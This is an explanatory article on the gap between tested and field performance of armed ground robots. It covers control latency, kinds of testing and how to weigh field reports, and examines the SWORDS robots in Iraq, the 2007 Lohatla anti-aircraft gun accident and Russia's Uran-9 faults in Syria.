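# Armed ground robots in combat: what field reports show about the gap between tested and deployed autonomy

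## How armed ground robots are controlled, tested and reported on

An armed ground robot is an uncrewed land vehicle that carries a weapon. Soldiers often call uncrewed land vehicles UGVs, for unmanned ground vehicles. Most UGVs are unarmed and haul supplies, fetch the wounded, clear mines or inspect suspected bombs. The US Army took three armed UGVs to Iraq in 2007, and Russia tried a much larger type in Syria in 2018. The war in Ukraine has since brought far more armed robots to the front.

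Armed ground robots have often performed better in tests by armies and manufacturers than in combat. This difference is the test-field gap. In most cases it does not show that machine autonomy failed, because a person was driving the vehicle and firing the gun remotely. To identify what failed in a given case, readers need to know how a person controls such a robot, what its tests covered, and how far to trust the people who reported on it afterwards.

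### From the operator's screen to the machine and back

In *Pandora's Box*, a 2010 paper for the US Naval War College, Lieutenant Colonel Lisa Shay divides a robot into three subsystems. The sensors are mainly cameras, sometimes with a thermal imager, a laser rangefinder, microphones or a satellite positioning receiver. The processor is a computer that turns sensor data into information, for instance that a wall is one foot ahead. The actuators, such as drive motors, an arm or a weapon, move the robot or act on its surroundings. Shay counts a robot as lethally armed only if it has an actuator built to kill, such as a rifle or a grenade launcher, so a bomb-disposal arm that could injure someone does not qualify. A fourth part, the control link, connects the robot to its operator by radio, satellite or cable.

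Under teleoperation, a person drives the robot by watching video from its cameras. Suppose the operator wants to stop at a doorway. A camera films the doorway, the processor encodes the video, and the control link carries it to the operator's screen. The operator judges the distance and lets go of the joystick. The command goes back over the link, the processor turns it into a signal to the motors, and the tracks stop. The operator learns whether the command worked only when the next pictures arrive. A command to fire takes the same route, except that the signal goes to the weapon mount instead of the motors.

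Each leg takes time. Shay works out the case of an operator in the United States and a robot in a tunnel or building overseas. The signal passes through a geostationary satellite 22,300 miles up, so the video needs about a quarter of a second to reach the operator and the command another quarter to return. At a slow walking pace of three feet per second, that gives:

3 ft/s × (¼ s + ¼ s) = 1.5 ft = 18 inches

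The robot travels those 18 inches before any command based on what it has just filmed can reach it. If it turns a corner and meets a bomb a foot away, it hits the bomb. Shay also assumes that the operator decides instantly. Half a second of human reaction would double the distance to three feet. At six miles an hour, the top speed of the small robots that Shay describes, the robot would travel more than four feet during the satellite delay alone. The pilot of a large drone can tolerate the same delay because a mountain is visible from miles away.

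Ground robot operators therefore stay close to their robots. In Shay's day, radio signals penetrated concrete, stone and steel so poorly that an operator in a city had to be within a few dozen yards of the robot, quite possibly within reach of the enemy. Ukrainian units now have more options. Jorge Rivero, a retired US Marine and bomb-disposal technician writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, lists Starlink satellite links, line-of-sight radio, fibre-optic cable and relay drones. Starlink's satellites orbit far lower than geostationary ones, which shortens the delay, but the terminals often deliver as little as 10 megabits per second, which reduces video quality. Russian jamming and interference from Ukraine's own jammers both degrade the radio links.

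Even with a working link, the operator has a poor view. Rivero drove a Talon, a small tracked robot, every day in Afghanistan in 2013. The US Army had mounted a gun on the same model for use in Iraq. On one mission, he spent nearly forty minutes driving it slowly down a shallow ravine towards a suspected bomb. None of its four cameras showed the ground just in front of the tracks, so every few metres he stopped, switched between the feeds and tried to picture the terrain in three dimensions from four grainy, flat images. His team and its guards were exposed the whole time. He had these difficulties without any enemy jamming or autonomous software.

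### Driving, aiming and the decision to fire

An onboard processor can respond without waiting for signals to travel to the operator and back, which is one reason to give it part of the work. Shay gives the example of a teleoperated robot whose motor cuts out four inches from a wall, whatever the operator commands. Shay calls this semi-autonomous because a person controls the main activities while the processor handles some behaviours. A behaviour is autonomous if the processor runs the actuators from sensor data without human intervention.

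The US Department of Defense uses the same words for a different distinction. Its *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, classifies weapons by who selects the target. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human input. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon can do the same, but it is designed to let a person stop the attack before the damage becomes unacceptable. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the targets, or the specific group of targets, that an operator has chosen. Its software may still find candidates, point them out to the operator, track and rank them, time the shot and guide the munition to the target. A "specific group" means something like one particular formation of tanks, not a whole class such as every tank of a certain model.

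A robot that stops automatically at walls but has a hand-operated gun is semi-autonomous in Shay's sense, even though its weapon has no automation. In the Pentagon's sense, a turret that follows a target a soldier has marked is a semi-autonomous weapon, even if the soldier steers the robot by hand. A single label for the whole robot doesn't show which functions are automated, so it is better to ask about driving, aiming and the decision to fire separately.

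| | Teleoperation | Supervised autonomy | Full autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | Operator steers through the cameras | Robot follows a route while a person watches and can step in | Robot finds its own way with nobody watching |
| Aiming | Operator points the weapon | Software tracks a target while a person watches and can correct it | Software finds and tracks targets unwatched |
| Decision to fire | Operator chooses the target and fires | Weapon chooses and attacks, and a person can stop it | Weapon chooses and attacks with nobody placed to stop it |

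The same robot can fall in a different column for each row. Supervised autonomy, the middle column, requires a working control link so that a person can step in. If the link fails, supervised autonomy becomes full autonomy unless the designers have provided otherwise. Whether the robot then stops, waits, returns or goes on is called its lost-link behaviour.

Böhm, Nohel and Zahradníček (2026), in *Combat UGVs in Recent Operations*, add that the difficulty of the mission and terrain matters as much as the division of labour between person and machine. "Autonomous driving" can mean following a track across an empty field or through rubble under fire, and success at the first is little evidence of success at the second. They also note that many of the vehicles called UGVs in current wars are operated mainly by remote control.

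Users may also allow a machine less autonomy than it is capable of. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius, an aerial drone from the American company Anduril. The company has marketed it as having an operator "on the loop", meaning that the drone can carry out a whole attack under a person's supervision. In a 2023 interview, however, Anduril's chief executive said that an operator makes the final decision on every target, which puts the person "in" the loop. The article also warns that contractors describe their products in whatever terms win contracts. A maker's use of the word "autonomous" is therefore weak evidence of what a machine did on a given day. The official vocabulary is also under revision. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update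 Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and to review it every year after that.

### What each test establishes

Engineers use a developmental test to check whether the machine meets its technical specification, usually on a test range and often with the maker's own staff at the controls. If the specification calls for a radio range of one kilometre, the testers drive the robot a kilometre away and see whether it still responds. A pass shows that the robot can do this under the test conditions.

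An operational test shows whether ordinary soldiers can do the real job with a weapon. US law, as quoted in AcqNotes' *Operational Test and Evaluation*, describes a field test "under realistic combat conditions" to determine whether the weapon is effective and suitable for "typical military users". *Realistic Operational Conditions Guidance 3.0*, from DOT&E, the Pentagon office that oversees these tests, lists some of what realism requires: typical operators and maintainers, equipment like what the factory will deliver, an adequate imitation of the enemy threat, and whole missions from beginning to end. Each requirement guards against misleading results. An expert driver can make up for a bad control panel, a hand-built prototype may break less often than the production model, and a test of one phase of a mission will miss a fault that appears in the next.

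Machines regularly do worse in operational tests than in developmental ones. The National Academies' *Reliability Growth* (2015) treats this difference in reliability as a known problem of American weapons programmes, which makes it hard to predict from developmental tests whether operational results will be acceptable. Its recommendations include making the stresses in developmental tests more typical of real use. Charles McQueary, then the Pentagon's director of operational testing, wanted the same thing in 2007. He wrote, as quoted by Ernest Seglie, that operational testing "should be a time of confirmation, not discovery". Part of the gap between test and field performance therefore appears before any enemy is involved. The rest appears afterwards, because an operational test imitates the threat as the testers understand it that year, while a real opponent watches the robots and changes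 its methods.

Safety certification assesses whether the machine is likely to cause unintended injury or damage. Directive 3000.09 groups it with developmental testing and reliability assessment, and calls for particular attention to "unintended engagements", the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target. A certificate does not show that a robot is useful, since one that never fired would be very safe in this respect. The directive, however, explicitly defines reducing failures as lowering the risk to an acceptable level while still accomplishing the mission.

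A certificate or test pass does not automatically apply in new circumstances. For example, an army that certifies a robot for use with a clear safety zone around it has learned little about how the robot would perform in a crowded street.

### What a field report can prove

A field report is any public account of performance in use, from an official evaluation to a clip on a soldier's channel. Böhm and colleagues, who had to compare robots in Syria, Gaza and Ukraine from such material, gave most weight to experiments and simulations, used technical studies for the machines' limitations, and treated open reports from the wars as context. They rate the evidence as medium to limited for Syria, low for Gaza and medium or somewhat better for Ukraine. Their weighting makes sense for judging what robots could do, but not for studying the gap between testing and deployment, because experiments are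 a form of testing. They also note that a simulation is only as good as its scenario. Evidence of how robots perform in the field has to come from field reports, some of which are much stronger evidence than others.

The best reports are official evaluations that go against the interest of the side that made them. Defence Blog's *Syrian combat trials expose flaws in Russia's unmanned mini-tank* recounts that in April 2018 A.P. Anisimov, a senior researcher at a Russian defence ministry institute, told a conference in St Petersburg that Russia's Uran-9 combat robot had proved incapable of its assigned tasks in Syria. Anisimov had access to the results and no evident motive to make them look worse. First-hand accounts by named operators, such as Rivero's, are the next best. They are more informative about how failures happen than about how often. Rivero names loss of communication as his team's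 most common cause of mission failure, but gives no count of missions.

Several reports by journalists and analysts may rely on the same source. The arms maker BAE Systems publicised the Uran-9's faults, including sensors that could not find targets more than 1.25 miles away. Defence Blog's *BAE Systems criticizes Russia's modern unmanned ground vehicle* presents this analysis alongside Anisimov's talk, and the Ukrainian writer Roman Kohanets cites Defence Blog in *From Hype to Humiliation*. At least two of these three accounts probably rely on Anisimov, so they are not three independent confirmations. Kohanets, whose country is at war with Russia, also overstates the failure in his headline, where he writes that the robot broke down "before seeing combat", although his article mentions combat trials in Syria.

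Statements and videos from units that use the robots, by contrast, tend to favor successes. A video can show that a robot reached a trench and fired, but not that robots usually do, because units choose what to publish and have little reason to publish a vehicle stuck in a ditch. Defense One's *Ukraine isn't just hurling attack drones; they're waging real robot warfare* (2025) remarks that even the hugely popular footage from Ukraine's FPV drones, small aircraft that a pilot flies through an onboard camera, offers only a narrow view of the robotic war. Makers' claims and staged demonstrations are the weakest evidence. Scripted demonstrations remove the surprises that a field report should record. European Security & Defence's *Russian UGV developments influenced by Ukraine War* (2024) describes Russian armed robots that supported infantry in a "scripted drill", and contrasts such exercises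 with the Uran-9's significant deficiencies in combat.

Much of the best evidence never becomes public. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that a Pentagon spokesperson declined to discuss any particular system when the news site asked about the department's reviews of autonomous weapons. Shay writes that the US Army never publicly explained what had happened when its 2007 trial in Iraq stopped. NATO JALLC's *Lessons Learned* describes NATO's formal procedure for handling observations. Members upload them, and leaders approve some as "lessons identified" and assign a body to plan a remedy. There can be a "lesson learned" only after these steps. That vetting should make the results more reliable than a press release. But NATO JALLC's *Operational and Tactical Level Observations from Russia's war against Ukraine* (2025) is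 open only to readers with the appropriate security clearance, and the public gets a factsheet.

The most common defect in these reports is that most omit the number of missions a unit attempted. Ten films of successful attacks could come from ten attempts or two hundred, a success rate of 100 percent or 5 percent. Percentages without a stated basis are no better. The Ukrainian General Staff credits robots with reducing personnel casualties by "up to 30 percent", and Rivero repeats the figure without a baseline or a period. Because nearly every case of armed robots in combat has this weakness, the public record can show that a kind of failure occurs, and often how it occurs, but only rarely its frequency.

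### Four kinds of failure

Directive 3000.09 defines failure broadly, as a real or perceived loss of intended function or an inability to perform as intended or designed. Its list of possible causes includes coding errors, jamming, human error and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield". Four narrower types of failure are more useful for comparing robots across wars. They describe what happened without attributing it to a person, a program or a broken part.

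A lost link is a failure of the control link, either complete or bad enough that the operator can no longer see what the robot sees or command it. In trials that Böhm and colleagues cite, jamming could cut a robot off from its control station entirely. Terrain can also break the link with no enemy present. Rivero's team lost contact whenever buildings or ditches came between the robot and its operator. The harm depends largely on the robot's lost-link behaviour, because a robot that stops in the open becomes a target, while the operator cannot correct one that carries on.

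Mistaken perception means that the person or software interpreting the sensor data misread the scene. The operator of a teleoperated robot may misjudge the depth of a ditch or take a civilian for a soldier on a blurred screen. Where software classifies targets, it can make such errors itself, and a supervisor who trusts it may fail to catch them.

Uncommanded behaviour is anything the robot does that no operator ordered. If the vehicle or its weapon moves without an order, this is called uncommanded movement. Uncommanded behaviour need not involve autonomy, since a loose wire or a corrupted radio signal can turn a motor. The term does not cover an autonomous action that somebody authorised in advance and then regretted.

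A workaround is a practice that operators adopt to do a job despite a fault or limit of the machine. When Rivero's robot lost its link, the team leader walked up and disarmed the bomb by hand, which the robot was meant to make unnecessary. Workarounds should be counted as failures, even though they often save the mission, because soldiers who rely on them are no longer using the system that was tested. They also make the record less accurate, since a unit that disarms the bomb may report a success, and the robot's fault is then missing from the figures.

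## Uncommanded movement: the SWORDS robots in Iraq, 2007 to 2008

In the summer of 2007, the US Army sent three armed robots to Iraq, where they stood in fixed positions behind sandbags and never fired in combat. Each SWORDS (Special Weapons Observation Remote Reconnaissance Direct Action System) was a Talon, the model that Rivero later drove in Afghanistan, with a light machine gun on a motorised mount. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Army's Latest Recruits for Iraq*, the robot fired only when the operator had identified a target on the video and pressed a button. The operator also drove and aimed it remotely, so machine autonomy cannot explain what went wrong.

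The SWORDS robots sometimes moved when nobody had told them to. Online, this grew into a false story that they had turned their guns on American troops in Iraq and that the Army had pulled them out. The people in a position to know, though, gave slightly inconsistent accounts.

### From cave entrances to a safety certificate

The idea for SWORDS came from a bomb-disposal unit overseas that wanted a way to clear threats from cave entrances. The Army's armament research centre at Picatinny Arsenal in New Jersey finished two demonstrators in little more than a month, according to its briefing *Lightweight Remotely Operated Weapon Systems* (Sebasto, 2005). One carried a grenade launcher and the other a rocket launcher. After trials with an Army brigade in the United States and Kuwait, the designers turned to rifles and machine guns. By 2005 each robot cost about $200,000.

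Safety testing took much longer. The first two rounds, in June 2004 and January 2005, included 100 hours of reliability testing. By May 2005 the Army had halted the tests so that engineers could address the findings. They still had to show that the weapon stayed safe when the control link dropped and that the operator would be alerted. Sebasto concluded that the robot needed design changes before it could operate in a war zone.

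The trade magazine National Defense followed the project from early on. In *First armed ground robot readied for deployment*, its reporter Stew Magnuson quoted Michael Zecca, the project officer at Picatinny, admitting that testing "has been a struggle". Zecca mainly wanted to ensure that the robot fired only when its user meant it to. By every account it did, but this did not rule out movement without a command.

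Zecca and Charlie Dean, a manager at the robot's maker, Foster-Miller, presented the test results in May 2006. *Special Weapons Observation Remote reconnaissance Direct action System (SWORDS)* (Dean and Zecca, 2006) lists a reliability requirement of 300 hours; two test robots logged 584 and 527. The robots passed tests in heat and cold, 400 hours of vibration, and a three-foot drop with only minor damage. They managed slopes of 40 percent lengthways and 20 percent sideways. Radio interference caused several faults, including loss of the video picture, but the testers recorded no safety problems from it. The Army also went beyond developmental testing by having soldiers try the robots in mock towns, at checkpoints and against a simulated enemy, but Dean and Zecca left those results to a separate Army report.

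Picatinny had also asked for three safety changes. Engineers disabled firing on the move because the gun mount had no stabilisation. They changed the firing controls so the operator could see when communications were degraded and had to follow a set sequence to arm and fire. They also added a kill switch that let the operator shut the robot down even beyond its useful combat range. The robot received its safety certification later that year.

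### Behind sandbags

Dean and Zecca expected combat units to have the robots by the summer of 2006. The three robots reached Iraq a year later and went to the 3rd Brigade of the 3rd Infantry Division, according to StrategyPage's *Infantry* (2007). Dean and Zecca had outlined jobs that involved a lot of driving, such as patrolling outside the base perimeter every few hours, scouting along streets, and searching the ground floors of buildings. The robots did none of this driving in Iraq. *Unpacking the idea of armed ground robots*, a column Magnuson wrote almost a decade later, says that the battlefield commander ordered troops to use them as remote weapon stations, and that sandbags weighed down the chassis.

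Robert Quinn, a vice president at Foster-Miller, told Magnuson in *Armed robots sidelined in Iraqi fight* that the decision came from senior Army leaders, who had safety concerns about sending the robots on combat missions. Both accounts may be true, since a commander in the field could have given the order to suit his superiors. A third possibility is that the Army had lowered its ambitions before the robots arrived, since StrategyPage reports that the official announcement described SWORDS as an armed sentry from the start.

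The best evidence on what the robots did in Iraq is a statement, reproduced by Shay, from Duane Gotvald, deputy manager of the Army's robotics project office. Gotvald said that the division had used them for surveillance and guard duty but had not yet used the machine gun in combat. He also said that "some technical issues still remain", without naming them. Shay describes the trial as halted before the robots fired a shot, but according to Gotvald's statement they were still in Iraq. Their use as mobile weapons had either stopped or never begun.

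### Conflicting accounts of the movement

Kevin Fahey, the Army's program executive officer for ground combat systems, said at a robotics conference in Pittsburgh in 2008 that the turret had moved without a command. The gun had never fired by itself, but Magnuson's report on the sidelined robots quotes Fahey as saying that "everybody lost confidence in it". He told Popular Mechanics that "the gun started moving when it was not intended to move". He did not say that this had happened in Iraq, or that the gun had pointed at anyone.

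Other outlets supplied those details. The Register's *US war robots in Iraq 'turned guns' on fleshy comrades* (2008) reported that the robots had turned on their masters almost as soon as they deployed, had tried to aim at them, and had been retired pending upgrades. The article joked about a "kill-droid rebellion", and its only evidence was Fahey's remark.

Foster-Miller replied that the story was an urban legend. Gizmodo's *Combat Robots Not Being Withdrawn From Iraq Says Company, Human Masters Safe*, summarising Wired's Danger Room blog, reports that company spokeswoman Cynthia Black acknowledged three uncommanded movements, all before certification. A loose wire caused one and a broken solder joint another. In the third, a motor burnt out and the robot slid backwards down a hill. Fahey himself then wrote to Danger Room that "SWORD is still deployed" and that the Army would expand its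 use of armed robots. Slashdot's *The Inside Story of the Armed Robot Pullout Rumor* quotes Popular Mechanics, whose interview had started the affair, as calling the result a "false online rumor", though the magazine added that Gotvald's "technical issues" remained a mystery.

Magnuson gave another version in a later column. Shortly before deployment, the Army demonstrated the robots to senior officers, and one robot showed "involuntary movement". In this version, the chassis moved rather than the gun. The robots then went to Iraq "under a cloud of mistrust", Magnuson wrote.

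Several points are well established despite these differences. The Army's representative and the maker, who had different interests, agreed that robots had moved without orders and that no gun had fired without orders. Neither said that any of these movements happened in Iraq. Both said in 2008 that the robots were still there, so the reported withdrawal had not happened. The design of the mount also makes the popular story unlikely. The gun could turn 30 degrees to either side according to Dean and Zecca, or 35 according to Sebasto. A gun that swung without orders could endanger a soldier in front of the robot, but it could not aim at someone behind the robot unless the whole vehicle turned too.

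It is harder to tell whether any movement happened after certification. If "shortly before deployment" means the first half of 2007, the demonstration came after the 2006 certificate, and Foster-Miller's chronology is wrong or its list is incomplete. But the Army had first planned to deploy in 2006, and a writer could easily have confused the two dates almost ten years later. Magnuson's column names no witness to the demonstration. Foster-Miller was selling the robots, so it had a reason to keep the list short and the dates early. It is also unclear which part moved. The whole robot slid on the hill, while the wire or the solder joint could have moved either the gun or the tracks, so Foster-Miller's list may or may not include Fahey's turret incident.

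### What the repairs could fix

If Foster-Miller's dates are right, the development programme deserves some credit, because engineers learned of the three faults before the robots were deployed. But each fault calls for a different kind of test.

A loose wire makes contact intermittently, so an inspector who switches the robot on at a bench may find nothing wrong. This is why testers shake machines for hundreds of hours. Black's account does not explain how the wire started a motor. In general, a broken connection can leave a stray voltage at a motor controller's input, and the controller may register that voltage as a command to move.

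The broken solder joint was probably a fault of workmanship or wear. A test of two robots has a fair chance of exposing a design error, because every robot of that type has it, but a weak joint may exist in only one robot and may hold for months before heat and jolting crack it. The 584 and 527 hours that the test robots logged are therefore decent evidence about the design but little evidence about the soldering in a robot built later.

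The burnt-out motor was another kind of failure, because it involved no false command. The robot slid because nothing held it on the slope once the motor had failed. Dean and Zecca's slope figures describe what a working robot could climb or cross. A tester would have had to disable a motor halfway up a slope to discover that the robot would slide.

Foster-Miller dealt with the wire and the solder joint by soldering connections twice and adding redundant circuits. This helps a great deal against single breaks. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one connection has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing during a deployment. If a second connection can do the same job and fails independently, the chance of losing both is:

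1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1 in 1,000,000

The real gain from a second wire is smaller, because both wires go over the same bumps and the same technician may have fitted them. A second wire also doesn't stop a wrong signal from reaching the motor through undamaged wiring.

The kill switch lets the operator stop an uncommanded movement only after it has begun, provided that the operator notices and the signal gets through. Until then the robot keeps moving, at up to seven feet per second by Dean and Zecca's figures. The switch would have been useless on the hill, since cutting the power to a robot with a dead motor does not stop it from sliding. Gizmodo's summary that there was "nothing much anyone could do" about the motor is too generous. A brake that closes when the power fails, like those on lifts, would hold a robot on a slope, although it would add weight and another part that could break.

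The arming sequence was a separate safeguard, so an uncommanded movement would have led to a stray shot only if a second fault had armed and fired the gun. The sequence offered less protection if the operator was already firing when the gun began to swing. Disabling fire while the robot moved was meant for ordinary driving, and Dean and Zecca do not say whether it would also have stopped the gun from firing during an uncommanded movement.

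### Why a certified robot stayed under suspicion

Fahey gave two reasons for caution. The Army had developed SWORDS in response to an urgent request from the field, and he said the rush had prevented thorough engineering. The robot had gone through two years of safety tests, but a long test programme can consist mostly of finding and patching faults in a rushed design. He also said that if something went badly wrong, the Army might be unable to field an armed robot for 10 to 20 years.

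By that reasoning, the commanders' decision was sensible. Three small robots could add very little to a brigade's strength, but if one shot an American or an Iraqi bystander, that could end all work on armed ground robots. Engineers had found and fixed certain faults, but testing could not rule out others, especially those that rarely cause failures. An officer who had seen or heard about a robot moving by itself had a vivid reason to expect another fault, and a certificate gave him only a general assurance against it.

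The sandbags were a sensible workaround. With the chassis pinned, the robot could not roll or slide. With the mount limited to about 30 degrees on each side, a gun that faced outwards would stay facing outwards whatever its motors did. The soldiers were therefore guarded against the fault whether it moved the chassis or the gun, and they did not need to know which account was correct. But a robot that could not move served only as an expensive gun stand, and Quinn asked of his own product, "why not just put it on a tripod".

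Distrust may not have been universal. StrategyPage reported in October 2007 that the brigade's commander had asked for twenty more robots. It gave no source, and in the same passage said there were no reports on how the first three had performed. If the request was real, the brigade may have found the robots useful as sentries, or three may have been too few to try anything else.

That second reading would fit Quinn's diagnosis, which he called a "chicken or the egg" situation. The Army had not worked out tactics and procedures for armed ground robots, such as who walks in front of the gun, who covers the robot when it gets stuck, and what a patrol does when the video feed fails. It could not work them out until it had enough robots to train with, but without tactics it had little reason to send robots on missions or buy more. *National Defense*'s *Gun-toting robots* relays critics' objections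 that a child with a baseball bat could defeat the machine, that someone could throw a blanket over it, and that insurgents could drive up and carry it off in a truck. Infantry who had practised guarding the robot might answer these objections, which better soldering could not.

Quinn had an obvious interest in arguing that the Army should buy more of his robots, and the problem was less circular than he made it sound. Soldiers had already tried SWORDS in several kinds of mission during the 2006 assessment, and in 2005 Sebasto had listed an early start on tactics among the project's benefits. A training unit in the United States could have continued that work with a handful of robots, without an enemy or live ammunition. Better tactics would not have addressed Fahey's complaint that the turret moved.

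Money was the other obstacle. The Army had authorised 80 more robots under an urgent equipment request. *Rifle Robots Rigged and Ready* (2007) quotes an Army spokesman, Lieutenant Colonel William Wiggins, blaming "limited funding" for the delay. Magnuson's 2008 report says that the responsible office had never sought the funds. At Sebasto's price of about $200,000 each, the 80 robots would have cost about $16 million, a small sum for an army fighting two wars. The lack of money therefore looks more like a sign of low priority than a separate cause. StrategyPage's statement that the 80 were already "on order" was wrong, because the Army never had them built.

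A successor called MAARS did what its makers wanted in a mock village at Fort Benning, Georgia, in 2010. Yet Magnuson wrote in his later column that American forces still had no armed ground robots in their inventory. The long delay Fahey had feared happened without the disaster he thought would cause it.

### The anti-aircraft gun at Lohatla

A disaster of roughly the kind that worried Fahey had happened in South Africa on 12 October 2007, a few months after SWORDS reached Iraq. During an exercise at the army's training centre at Lohatla, an Oerlikon 35 mm anti-aircraft gun swung out of its line of fire and killed nine soldiers. The gun had computerised functions but was not choosing targets that day, though commentators have often treated the accident as an early case of a robot killing people.

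The fullest early account is the defence minister's statement to parliament, *M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka* (Lekota, 2007). Eight twin-barrelled guns, each with a crew of four, stood in a row 20 metres apart to fire at ground targets. The crews had set the guns to manual mode, in which they aimed each gun at its target and then clamped the barrels in place. In electric mode, the barrels move freely within limits set by computer. The gun at the right-hand end jammed, and technicians repaired it while the others went on shooting. When its crew resumed firing, it swung completely to the left and fired 15 to 20 shells along the row in under a second. Nine soldiers died and 15 were injured. Two days earlier, another battery had done the same exercise with eight guns, each of which fired between 500 and 800 rounds without trouble.

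The order of events in Lekota's account suggests that only the gun's swing was uncommanded. The crew had resumed firing, so they may have ordered the burst, which killed people because the barrels were no longer pointing where the crew had clamped them. An arming sequence like the one on SWORDS gives little protection in this situation.

Lekota announced the findings of a military board of inquiry on 25 January 2008. The board concluded that a mechanical link had broken between the gearbox that turns the gun and the lever that selects hand or motor drive (Semono 2008, *Lekota*). A pin had already failed on a gun of this kind in another country, and the manufacturer had not told South Africa. Inspectors then found sheared pins in 10 of the army's 48 guns. The army had used the type since 1991, and the guns had shown no sign of the problem when each fired 500 to 800 rounds in the earlier exercise.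 The board recommended a redesign, then an operational test before the army accepted the guns again.

Engelbrecht (2008) reports in *Software acquitted* that the board and the police both ruled out software and human negligence. Richard Young, an engineer whose company had worked on upgrades of South African air-defence guns, rejected the finding on negligence. He had heard that the end-stops, which physically prevent a gun from turning beyond its permitted arc and also disconnect its power, were not in place. If Young is right, the broken pin caused the gun to swing, and the missing stops allowed it to swing far enough to hit the next crew. The board may therefore have been right about the pin but too lenient towards those who set up the range.

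Young had also suspected software earlier. He told ITWeb in October 2007 that he had seen a gun go out of control several times during trials in the mid-1990s, and that he had heard of a warning from Oerlikon that the model was not designed for fully automatic control. South Africa had automated its guns anyway, without the maker's help. Young saw the trials himself, but they involved an automatic system, and the crews at Lohatla had the guns on manual. The sheared pins in nine other guns, if the ten include the one that failed, are stronger evidence for the mechanical explanation. Jim O'Halloran of Jane's, the defence publisher, had also favoured a mechanical cause. Engadget's *Software glitch "unlikely" to blame for deadly cannon incident, expert says* (2007) quotes him as saying that it was "not a robot gone out of control", although he guessed that a shell had jammed, not that a pin had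 sheared.

Even the number of shots is uncertain. The day after the accident, Hosken, Schmidt and du Plessis (2007), in *9 killed in army horror*, reported hundreds of shells. Engelbrecht gives eight in two seconds, and the Mail & Guardian's *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (2007) describes a burst lasting an eighth of a second. The inquiry's full report could settle this and the question of the end-stops, but the government had still not published it when Lindiwe Sisulu was defence minister. Politicsweb's *RELEASE LOHATLHA REPORT* reports a complaint from Pieter Groenewald, an opposition member of parliament, who asked why the gun's static safety pins, which should have limited its field of fire, had not stopped it when the mechanical pin broke.

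## Russia's Uran-9 in Syria and the smaller robots that followed

In 2017, ten years after SWORDS reached Iraq, Russia sent a much larger armed robot, the Uran-9, to Syria. It is five metres long, weighs 12 tons, and carries a 30 mm cannon, a machine gun and anti-tank missiles. Its performance is better documented than that of SWORDS, for which there are only a handful of conflicting statements. In April 2018 the defence ministry researcher Andrei Anisimov presented a list of the Uran-9's faults, many with figures, to the St Petersburg conference.

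Almost all of these were faults of a teleoperated machine. Bendett (2018), in *Russian Ground Battlefield Robots*, describes the Uran-9 as a vehicle that people have to operate remotely, and Anisimov named low autonomy as a weakness of such robots. Kohanets credits the Uran-9 with a limited ability to act alone if the signal fails, and even to find and attack targets without direction. The published versions of Anisimov's findings mention neither function, so they give no reason to think the robot chose any targets itself in Syria.

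### Whether the robot saw combat

The Russian company JSC 766 UPTK unveiled the Uran-9 at an arms fair in September 2016, according to Army Technology's *Uran-9*. A full set had two robots, a transporter and a mobile control station, according to Defence Blog, though Bendett expected the robots to work in teams of three or four. Army Recognition's *Strong failures of Russian Uran 9 tank robot in Syria* (2018) says the Uran-9 was deployed to Syria in May 2017.

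The Russian military did not announce the deployment until May 2018, and some observers doubted it. The military news site SOFREP pointed out that nobody had heard of an Uran-9 fighting in Syria, although Russian media had often shown the Uran-6, an unarmed mine-clearing robot. Russia wanted to export the Uran-9 and had good reason to publicise its combat debut. Anisimov's findings, which reached the English-language press in June, largely confirmed the deployment, because a defence ministry researcher was unlikely to have invented two thermal sight breakdowns on a robot that had never left Russia.

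The conditions the robots faced there are less clear. The blog btvtinfo (2019), which published the list in English, reports that the faults were found in "combat use". Edmonds and Bendett (2022), in *Russian Military Autonomy in a Ukraine Conflict*, instead quote the phrase "near-combat conditions". No version of the list attributes a fault to enemy fire or jamming. If the robots met neither, the results would probably have been worse against a capable opponent.

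### What Anisimov reported

The list below combines the versions published by Defence Blog, Bendett and btvtinfo.

| Function | Result in Syria |
|---|---|
| Control distance (designed for up to 3 km, or 6 km for a team) | 300 to 500 m on average among low-rise buildings |
| Keeping control | 17 losses of up to a minute and two of up to an hour and a half |
| Finding and identifying targets | 2 km at most |
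| Detecting enemy sights and observation devices | Failed, with many false signals |
| Thermal sight | Two failures |
| Operators' gun-sight screens | Monochrome, with low resolution |
| 30 mm cannon | Six delays and one failure |
| Missile launch circuits | Eight faults |
| Firing on the move | Not possible, because weapons and sights lacked stabilisation |
| Running gear | Unreliable rollers and suspension springs |

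Bendett calculates that the robot lost up to nine-tenths of its intended range. The loss of usable ground was greater still. If the control station stays put, the area within reach grows with the square of the distance:

(300 m ÷ 3,000 m)² = 1/100 

(500 m ÷ 3,000 m)² = 1/36

A robot on a 300-metre link can therefore cover about 1 percent of the area implied by the 3 km design range, and one on a 500-metre link about 3 percent. The comparison is a little unfair, since the 3 km figure was probably for open ground. A range of 300 to 500 metres was respectable compared with the few dozen yards that Shay gave for small robots in a city. But at that distance the operators were within rifle range of anyone fighting the robot, and a buyer relying only on the brochure would have planned to keep them kilometres away.

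The versions closest to the conference agree on a range of 300 to 500 metres, but some outlets give lower figures. Army Recognition gives 33 to 54 metres around "high-rise" buildings, which is almost certainly a conversion error. The Russian figures convert to 328 to 547 yards, and dividing those by ten gives nearly the same numbers. The National Interest's *This Is the Robot Tank Russia Used in Syria* gives 300 to 400 metres.

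The losses of control are harder to interpret, and Task & Purpose, another military news site, said in 2018 that it was unclear what "loss of control" meant. The most natural reading is that the control link failed, but a frozen computer at either end would look the same to the operator. It is also unknown what the robot does when it loses the link. If it kept going at its top off-road speed of 15 miles per hour, it would have covered about 400 metres in a one-minute loss.

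Nor can anyone work out how often control failed, because the published findings omit how many hours the robots ran, how many missions they attempted and how many robots took part. The longest that the 19 losses can have lasted altogether is:

(17 × 1 min) + (2 × 90 min) = 197 min

If the robots ran for 20 hours in total, they were out of control for up to 16 percent of the time. If they ran for 200 hours, the figure falls to 1.6 percent. An army might accept the lower rate but would surely reject the higher one. There is also no count of rounds fired to compare with the cannon's seven malfunctions.

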